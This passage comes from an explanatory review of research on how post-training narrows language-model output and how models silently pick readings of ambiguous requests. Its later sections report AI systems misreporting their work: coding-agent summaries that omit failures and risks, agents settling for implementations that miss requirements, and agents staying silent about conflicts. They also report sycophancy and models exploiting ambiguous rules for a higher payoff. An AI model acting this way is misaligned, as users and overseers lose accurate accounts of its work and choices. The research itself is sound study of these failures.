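| 0.001 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰% | 0.5% |

At small β, forward KL clearly concentrates the model less than reverse KL does, though GX-Chen and colleagues tend to obscure this by emphasising what the two penalties share. But even with forward KL, 199 users in 200 would get the same reading at β = 0.001. When the readings score equally, both penalties preserve the reference model's split, so neither would correct a 90/10 imbalance.

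*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that forward KL and a related penalty improved results on mathematics and SQL, both for single attempts and for several attempts at the same problem. The improvement may come more from how the penalty is computed than from the shape of the optimum. The method computes it on responses sampled from the initial policy, so an answer that the current policy has dropped can still appear in training.

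### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the rewards so that the best policy is spread out. **Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation** (MARA) starts with a threshold above which a response counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most probable and calls it the anchor, *z*. Every good response *y* then receives the reward

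R(*z*) + β × (log π_ref(*z*) − log π_ref(*y*))

and responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference. With a 90/10 reference, scores of 1 and β = 0.05, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1.11 and the best policy becomes 50/50. Differences in score above the threshold no longer matter.

On the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often in the required format. The evidence from open-ended requests is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model and counted the distinct answers among ten samples per prompt. The average was 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA showed no gain over GRPO on a second measure, based on similarity of meaning. In a drug-design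 task, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the variation between runs was often about as large as the gain.

**Inverse probability scaling** (IPS), the remedy from Sinha and colleagues, divides each response's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. Suppose a group of ten contains five answers in sense A, three in sense B and two wrong ones. Each A answer gets 1/0.5 = 2, each B answer gets 1/0.3 = 3.33, and the wrong ones still get 0. The group average is 2, so the advantage is 0 for A, +1.33 for B and −2 for a wrong answer. Probability moves from wrong answers to B until A and B are equally likely. In the idealized version, each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward, so rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 lead to a split of about 53/47.

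Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several answers fit the evidence and the complete list of valid answers is known. They trained Gemma-3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, with a KL penalty in every condition, and measured the share of valid answers that appeared in its samples:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of interventions | 16% | 44% |
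| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions that fit observed results | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, though on small puzzles. The 44% comes from the best of fifteen combinations of group size and a limit on how far rewards can be scaled up. The worst combinations, with groups of four, reached 18%, because four samples give only a crude estimate of how common an answer is. In the paper's own drug-design experiments, IPS raised the number of high-scoring molecules from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one.

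Making probability proportional to reward works well when wrong answers get a reward of exactly zero. With graded scores, however, a hundred poor responses scoring 0.1 each would together get five times as much probability as two good ones scoring 1 each. Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged but would change the probabilities under IPS.

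Lochab and colleagues propose a third method, which keeps the total credit for correct responses fixed and gives more of it to the less probable ones. On five mathematics benchmarks and three models, the method raised the average chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points compared with GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt changed by −2.0 to +0.2 points. A mathematics problem usually has one answer and many ways of reaching it, so the method preserves different solutions to one question rather than different readings of it.

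### Recognising a different and equally good reading

MARA needs only a reward threshold and the reference model's probabilities. It doesn't check whether two responses differ in meaning, and its target gives equal probability to every good *text*. If there are a thousand good ways to word an answer in sense A and ten good ways to word one in sense B, A gets 99% of the probability. This is hardly a problem when the whole answer is "1" or "2", but it would be with explanations in prose.

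IPS needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same outcome. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a grid had two equally rewarded end points, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. GRPO ended up almost always going to the first, whereas IPS kept both in use by counting end points instead of paths. For HypoSpace, the researchers could compare the structures of the answers exactly. For the film request, a developer could run each query and group those that return the same list. Free-form advice has no such test, so another model would probably have to judge whether two answers reflect different readings.

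Both methods also rely on the original reward to identify good answers. If the stored result for the film request is based on sense A, an answer in sense B earns 0, and 0 divided by any frequency is still 0. MARA would leave that answer below the threshold. A reward model might give B partial credit, but a threshold low enough to admit B would also admit poor answers in sense A.

Even a perfect repair wouldn't necessarily help the person asking. If 70% of users mean sense A, a policy that always answers in sense A matches 70% of them. A policy that gives each sense half the time, as both methods aim to do when the scores are equal, matches only 50%. The extra variety helps someone who draws several answers and compares them, but a user who sees only one answer is more likely to get the wrong films.

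Concentrating on one response can be the better result. If a policy always ran both queries and labelled the two lists, its responses would have no variety, but every user would get the films they wanted. Training would settle on that response only if it scored highest, and ordinary comparisons don't give it the highest score when annotators split 70/30.

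## How far post-training narrows what models say

In theory, post-training can narrow a model to a few kinds of response, but how much it does so depends on the penalty, the length of training and the data. Researchers have measured this narrowing mainly on open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories or metaphors, and rarely on ambiguous ones. Their results directly show loss of variety, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a model settles on fewer readings of an ambiguous instruction.

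### How researchers measure variety

The usual method is to sample many responses to the same prompt and score how much they differ. The common scores are:

- distinct word sequences, which is the number of different sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length
- embedding distance, for which a separate model turns each response into a vector (its embedding), and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs, so 0 means the responses are all alike
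- contradiction, for which a classifier judges whether pairs of responses contradict or imply each other
- clusters of meaning, which come from grouping nearby embeddings or from having a language model label each response's main idea
- entropy over a fixed list of options, which converts into an effective number of options (a 70/30 split between two options counts as 1.84)

None of these measures counts readings by itself. The two SQL queries for the film request differ only by a pair of brackets, so their word sequences and embeddings would probably be almost the same. Two differently worded explanations of sense A could score as further apart. Clusters built from embeddings have the same problem. A contradiction classifier might detect that one response applies the budget to both genres and another only to thrillers, but not if each response is a bare list of titles. Entropy works only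 after someone has listed the readings and sorted the responses by them.

The scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a released version from each stage of training. On story prompts, the finished reasoning model told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied words. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues add that a set of responses can stay widely spread even after a viewpoint has disappeared from it.

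### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it with reinforcement learning against a reward model, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version of the model, before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the later summaries to be better, but summaries of the same post became much more alike in both wording and embedding, though their contradiction score did not differ meaningfully. Summaries of different posts lost much less variety.

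Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following, which is closer to the film request. They suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, fail on longer answers.

They also found that a stronger KL penalty further reduced the variety of summaries for a given post. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the best policy, under which a larger β keeps the policy closer to its more varied reference. A large enough β would prevent the policy from moving at all, so the effect must reverse at some higher β. Their result suggests that real training runs can end far from the theoretical optimum.

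In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models answered 7 most often, but only by a modest margin. The post-trained models gave 7 far more often, and Meta's post-trained version gave it most of the time. Post-training thus strengthened an existing preference, much as GX-Chen and colleagues found with the choice between 1 and 2.

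In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent who could see its probabilities searched the most likely one. A player choosing perfectly at random would win about 86% of rounds. The larger base model won 76%, and Meta's post-trained version won 31%.

West and Potts ran small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. People rated a poem by the base model the most original in all four contests, but the base model won on overall preference in only one. Preference barely correlated with originality (−0.08) and correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34). These correlations are rough because there were so few poems, but they are consistent with typicality bias, since training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems over unusual ones.

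### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of finished models, draws on 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues revised ambiguous queries for clarity, which removed much of what makes an instruction underspecified. When two answers to a query differ, they usually offer different ideas for the same task rather than different readings of it.

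For 100 of its queries, one study sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the study's main example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

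Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the two clusters. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. Some responses offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original study's data from 43 of its models, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in 3.3%.

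The two-cluster description is wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied. Among the 617 new responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. However, the choice of topic made the original claim look stronger, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

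Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the baseline is too low. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, about 0.1 to 0.2, though they noted in one version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that, since they share a topic and usually a length and style. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

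Part of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody yet knows how often their answers would be this similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

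Jiang and colleagues concluded that the problem must be fixed in training, since the special sampling method helped so little. Schaeffer and colleagues show that changing the prompt can also help. They tested five rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, and all five raised most measures of embedding variety. The strongest rewordings clearly moved models away from the most common idea, whose share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The evidence that rewording produced more ideas is weak, because the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the labelling model could not classify about 40% of the responses to the reworded prompts.

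**Reward models and disagreement.** Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges correlated less well with the average human rating when responses were close in quality or annotators disagreed. This agrees with the earlier finding that reward models fail to detect split votes. However, the drop is partly a statistical effect, because selecting responses with similar ratings leaves less variation to predict and would lower the correlation even for a scorer that was just as accurate on them. Some subsets were also tiny, such as the 2% of responses with the most disagreement (15 out of 750).

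### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can state how often it should give each answer and still give only one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. Across seven such targets, the most common answer accounted for more than 94% of calls.

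Raising the temperature, which evens out a model's probabilities before it samples, could not undo this narrowing. On some targets the logits of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the second answer less than a millionth as likely as the first. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

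They then asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call. The error, meaning the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, fell from about 0.5 to 0.03. The drop is less remarkable than it looks because the prompt contained the target and the model only had to repeat it.

A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. When GPT-4o played 100 people with different demographic profiles, one per call, its pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the overall distribution directly. In a separate check, 57% of profile-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls, although real people who share a profile often disagree.

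The same may be true of ambiguous requests. A model that always answers the film request in sense A might still be able to list both senses and estimate that 30% of users mean B. Jang and colleagues did not test this, but if it is true, asking a model for the possible readings would reveal more than sampling it repeatedly.

### When models are too varied

Low variety is a fault only relative to some target. Skobelev and colleagues divide the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

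Researchers tested four small post-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. Three were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. The researchers then had the models write Python programs and measured how similar the programs were in structure. Both Gemma models were narrower than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied. The lowest median ratio was 0.74.

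More varied code does not necessarily reflect more readings of an instruction, because two programs can have different structures and still do the same thing. For an ambiguous task, coding models often generate programs that all behave the same way.

Fine-tuning on human answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could do harm: the model that began near 1 reached 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining error:

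|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

where C is the chance that two answers match. Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing the divergence on the right, so the closer it comes to succeeding, the closer the model's variety must come to people's. The surveys, however, contain many people's answers to each question, whereas ordinary instruction data usually has only one response per prompt.

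### Narrowing at each stage of training

Studies of finished models, such as *Artificial Hivemind* and its re-evaluation, cannot show whether pretraining or a particular later stage made the responses alike. Researchers need to compare versions of the same model from before and after each stage to find out.

Three studies measured this narrowing in pipelines that end with reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes between supervised fine-tuning and that last stage, and trains the policy on annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. The Think version was trained on the worked reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version was trained on a broader mix of sources.

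| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think: embedding distance, as a share of the base model's (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct: same measure | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the open Tulu 3 training recipe: hide-and-seek wins (West and Potts) | 67% | 41% | 25% | 22% |
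| Llama 3.1 70B with the same recipe: hide-and-seek wins | 76% | 53% | 35% | 33% |
| OLMo 2: sampling error, where higher is worse (Jang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO account for nearly all of the narrowing, and reinforcement learning for very little. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' result, because reinforcement learning was the preference-training stage in their pipeline and DPO is that stage here. It is also compatible with the theory, because DPO has the same optimal policy π\* as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the argument about small differences in reward applies to DPO too.

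Reinforcement learning came last, when there was less variety left to lose. On one set of school mathematics problems, it still reduced the Instruct version's variety by a further 37% of the base model's level. Jang and colleagues caution that post-training stages build on each other, so the figures show at which stage variety was lost but not what each method would do alone.

The data mattered as much as the method. The Instruct version was fine-tuned from the Think version's fine-tuned model, and this further training on broader examples raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Results also depend on how variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based steps affect the variety of next-word predictions and of whole outputs differently.

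Jang and colleagues checked whether any additional training would have the same effect. The base version of Qwen2.5 had a sampling error of 0.20. A version with much more pretraining, largely on code, had 0.17, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.54. They also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model in steps, and the error grew as they added more. This is good evidence that instruction tuning causes the increase, at least in models of this size.

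Karouzos and colleagues also examined versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and they suggest that training without a KL penalty may help. Their design doesn't support this, because the reinforcement learning stage of the Think and Instruct versions had no KL penalty either. The direct versions had also changed less from the base model, solving 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think version.

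Some of the variety lost in post-training is only variety in mistakes, which a better model makes less often. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on two sets of programming tasks, 38% and less than 10% remained.

The 38% figure came from MBPP, the source of the exercise about the largest value in a mixed list. MBPP's tests accept only one reading of each exercise, so some of the variety that this calculation counts as error may have come from reasonable readings.

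## Readings chosen silently on the user's behalf

A test that accepts only one reading can also show whether a model chose the reading the test's author intended. Richter and Papadakis used such tests to measure how often coding models settle on a single reading of an underspecified task, and how often that reading is wrong.

### Semantic collapse in code

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. For MBPP, it used existing ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 task descriptions. HumanEval (164 short functions) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems) each had one underspecified version.

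Each model wrote up to ten programs per task. Two programs counted as the same reading if they gave the same output on every test input, even if their code differed. Richter and Papadakis call it *semantic collapse* when all of a model's programs for a task behave alike. The collapse is detrimental if that behaviour fails the benchmark's tests.

| Underspecified tasks | One behaviour in ten programs: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | One behaviour, and wrong: GPT-4.1-mini |
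|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 60% | 50% | 73% | 23% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66% | 56% | 50% | 32% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 65% | 57% | 57% | 50% |
| HumanEval | 87% | 76% | 90% | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50% | 53% | 45% | 32% |

Across the three models, the sampled programs all behaved in the same wrong way on 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of the original tasks. When GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs for an ambiguous task agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time, so agreement between samples is poor evidence that the programs do what the user meant.

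A model that writes ten matching programs for a task may still have other readings of it. By the bound that Richter and Papadakis use, ten matching programs show with 95% confidence only that all other behaviours together have a probability below 26%. Getting that figure under 1% would take about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for one pass through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per task.

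The Qwen3 figures need some caution. Qwen3's collapse rate on ambiguous tasks fell from 73% to 24% when the sample grew from 10 programs to 25, while the other two models' rates fell by only 6 or 7 points. Its pass rates on the incomplete tasks are also identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at every sample size, which may be a copying error.

Collapse matters in practice because some tools decide whether a prompt needs clarifying by checking whether sampled programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini. If its programs differed, the model asked a question about the difference, and a second language model, which was given the intended program, played the user and answered. Otherwise, the conversation ended.

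On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, still 24.5 points below the 75.8% achieved with the original descriptions. The pass rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3% on incomplete tasks, but only from 11.2% to 13.8% on contradictory ones.

In about half of the final failures on ambiguous tasks, the model never asked a question because its programs all behaved in the same wrong way. In the rest, it asked and still ended up wrong. It could only ask about differences between its own programs, so if two programs shared a basic misreading, it might ask about empty lists rather than the misreading.

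Richter and Papadakis also report that detrimental collapse rose during these conversations, from 23.0% to 48.7% on ambiguous tasks. A conversation ends when all the programs agree, so every failure that remains by then counts as detrimental collapse, and 48.7% is 100% minus the pass rate. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the questions did harm.

"Wrong" here means only that a program fails the benchmark's hidden tests, so a defensible reading can count as wrong. When a task description contradicts itself, passing the tests may require violating part of it. The tests also check only behaviour, so stating an assumption in a comment would not change the result.

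Some of the failures are probably not misreadings. On LiveCodeBench, the original descriptions already led to a single wrong behaviour in 18% to 32% of tasks, and underspecifying them did not raise that rate. These problems are hard, and a model can make the same mistake ten times on a task it has understood. HumanEval's failure rate is low because its descriptions still contain example inputs and outputs that settle much of the ambiguity.

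Because the defects were deliberate, the rates don't show how often models silently choose a reading of ordinary prompts. They also don't show that post-training causes this behavior, since Richter and Papadakis didn't test any base models.

### Requirements that developers leave out

A developer who builds a product on a language model writes a prompt once and reuses it for every customer, so anything missing from it affects them all. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three products: a travel adviser, a product description writer and a code explainer. Each prompt stated ten of its product's requirements. The researchers then used automatic checks to measure how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met the stated and unstated requirements.

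In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but on average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left out. Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Developers are also most likely to miss conditional requirements when trying out a prompt, because the condition may not arise in the first few tests.

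A model update can change a default even when the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. After an update, scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

Stating every requirement in the prompt does not fully solve the problem, because the rate at which models met the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as a prompt grew from one requirement to 19.

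These omissions are a looser kind of underspecification than the film request. A travel plan without a weather warning may still be what the customer asked for. But the model left the warning out by default, when that choice was the developer's to make.

### Requests that become clear over several turns

A silent choice may do harm even in a conversation where the user can add the missing detail later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

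On SQL, the kind of task closest to the film request, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the complete requests correctly, but only 46% when the details came in stages. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models given all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could answer at several turns and received the score of its best attempt.

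Laban and colleagues measure a model's best results separately from its consistency. The 90th-percentile score fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. They attribute this partly to models answering too early, filling in missing details with assumptions and then building on their own earlier answers. Warning the model in the system prompt that the request would be incomplete improved performance by only about 1%, while repeating all the earlier requirements at every turn improved it by 15% to 20%.

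The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a model will simply drop an early assumption once it learns more, even though the user was simulated, the tasks all had checkable answers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and gives them more chance to find out what the user wants. "Task alignment" is the paper's term for agreeing on the task before carrying it out. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which something important stays hidden, in this case the user's full request, which the model can only infer from the conversation. At each turn, the model can ask something or commit to doing the task.

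In one case, the user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the researchers separately asked the model to rank 15 candidate tasks, including the real one. With requests this vague, when the 14 models committed to a reading, they ranked the right task first in an average of 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing.

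GPT-5.4 committed after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 of the 15 allowed turns, depending on the domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini models took about four to six. Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight turns and still did poorly in shopping. Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

With less vague shopping requests, people identified the right product in 48% of 50 sessions, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. When the models guessed from the transcripts of the human sessions instead of their own, their median rose to 49.5%. The models could use the information once people had obtained it by asking good questions. With only five products and one session per person, the size of the human advantage is uncertain.

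The study also gives some evidence that further training can reduce premature commitment in post-trained models. Reinforcement learning for this task cut the share of shopping cases in which Qwen3.5-9B was confidently wrong from 53.0% to 18.8%. Most of the cases that were no longer confidently wrong became uncertain rather than correct, and accuracy rose only from 15.2% to 23.6%.

### What coding agents leave unsaid

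A coding agent works on a whole project for many steps, so it can silently choose many readings before the user sees any result. Some agents are instructed to make these choices. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of incomplete client requirements, the base prompt instructs the coding agent to choose a reasonable implementation where the materials give no details and to report honestly anything unfinished. But a completed feature based on a guess may not count as unfinished, so the agent may not report the guess.

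Agents can also consider an implementation that meets a requirement and then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "specification satisficing". The user may see only the implementation the agent chose. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

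Current products differ in whether they tell the user about a conflict. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in which a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code did so in none of its six. The sample is small, but a split this clean suggests that silence depends on how developers train and set up their agents.

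Agents usually finish with a summary of their work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A useful summary leaves out most actions, so we can infer little from this figure alone about whether the summaries omitted important choices.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks, including failures, risks and decisions. A language model that read the agent's full record answered 92.7% correctly, but one that read only the agent's reports to the user answered 52.0% correctly. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked.

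In one project, an agent found that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its reports didn't explain this. A supervisor could have learned of the problem by asking, but had no reason to ask.

### Assumptions about what the user wants to hear

A request can be clear about its subject but not about what kind of response would help. Someone who asks "am I in the wrong?" may want an honest judgement or comfort. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or affirm them excessively. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that it often comes from a wrong guess about whether the user wants judgement or comfort.

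Researchers prompted models to give their three most likely interpretations of a user, with a probability for each. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to annoyance at the restrictions, 0.3 to seeking justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms. Across several sets of questions about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the models' interpretations. For ordinary chatbot requests, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

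A model asked for its assumptions might just invent plausible ones, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a link between the stated assumptions and the model's internal activations. They had models score users on traits such as validation-seeking, then trained a linear probe for each trait, a simple formula that predicts the score from the activations. The probe's weights give a direction **v** in activation space. During a response, the researchers replaced the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, where a negative α weakens the supposed assumption.

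Weakening the assumption that users want validation or emotional support made two Llama models less validating. At the strengths tested, this lowered a reward model's score for response quality by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy worked about as well but could cut that score by more than half.

This supports a causal link, though the directions may also capture style or another related feature. Steering one trait, the assumption that users seek objectivity, made models more evasive, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Steering also had little effect on factual errors. Asking a model for its assumptions can make its next response more sycophantic, so asking doesn't simply reveal what the model would have done anyway.

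Cheng and colleagues suggest that models carry over expectations from conversations between people. For messages worded to seek reassurance, annotators expected emotional support or encouragement in 94% of cases when the message was to a person, and in 58% when it was to an AI. But the two tasks were also worded differently. In one, annotators judged what support the asker was seeking, and in the other, what they themselves would expect after putting the question to an AI. Since reassurance was still the more common expectation from an AI, the problem with these messages is less that models guess the user wants it than that they guess silently, when annotators expected something else in 42% of cases.

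### Ambiguity that a model exploits

A model that silently chooses a reading may still have understood what the user meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

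A second experiment used the same ambiguity as the film request. In a card game, a player earned 10 points if a card was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a heart-shaped black card with an H. It first worked out that the card earned 10 points, then regrouped the conditions so that only diamond-shaped cards could earn 10, and claimed 90.

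Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a version in which the two payoffs were swapped. A model that always placed the brackets the same way would average halfway between the payoffs, so a higher average meant that it tended to choose the reading with the higher payoff. Of the three closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the rules most, though it remained far from the maximum, and GPT-4o exploited them least. The experiment's tax version is harder to interpret because many models responded that the government would prefer people to pay less.

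The researchers gave the models a conflicting goal, so these results show what the models can do rather than what they usually do. Convenience may have a similar effect without such a goal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. They noticed that it consistently assumed users lived in Washington state when working out prices for Seattle's children's museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed they lived elsewhere when working out prices for the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box.

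### Stating the assumption as a remedy

For the film request, the model can say in one sentence that the budget applies to both genres, but this helps the 30% of users who meant sense B only if they notice the sentence. If half of them do, the share of all users left with the wrong films falls from 30% to 15%.

The first difficulty with longer tasks is the number of assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) counts a choice as an implicit assumption if the prompt doesn't state it, the code depends on it, and another choice would also satisfy the prompt but change the program's behavior. In 180 deliberately ambiguous programming tasks, the code contained an average of 3.8 such assumptions. For example, a request to find two numbers that add up to a target doesn't specify whether to return the numbers or their positions, or what to return if there is no such pair. If a model listed every choice,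 users would soon have trouble finding the one that matters.

A model also has to identify its assumptions correctly. Wu had open-weight models list their assumptions and scored the lists against reference annotations using F1, which penalises both missed and spurious items and equals 1 for a perfect list. The best score was 0.816 under a loose comparison, but 0.66 when each item had to name the same design decision as the reference. A list with that score could omit a serious assumption, such as that the program stores passwords with a weak hash.

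The wording also has to carry enough information. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the largest group of facts that readers couldn't recover from reports were ones the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding a bare mention made no detectable difference. Adding evidence from the record raised recovery by 18.9 points compared with a mention alone, though the researchers selected that evidence knowing the correct answers. A statement like "I made some assumptions about the budget" would therefore probably be of little use.

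Users may not notice that a model has chosen a reading for them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites earlier laboratory studies in which programmers accepted generated code without checking it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to use Magentic-UI to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it had failed to find. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two of the twelve noticed that the agent had made an assumption about where they lived.

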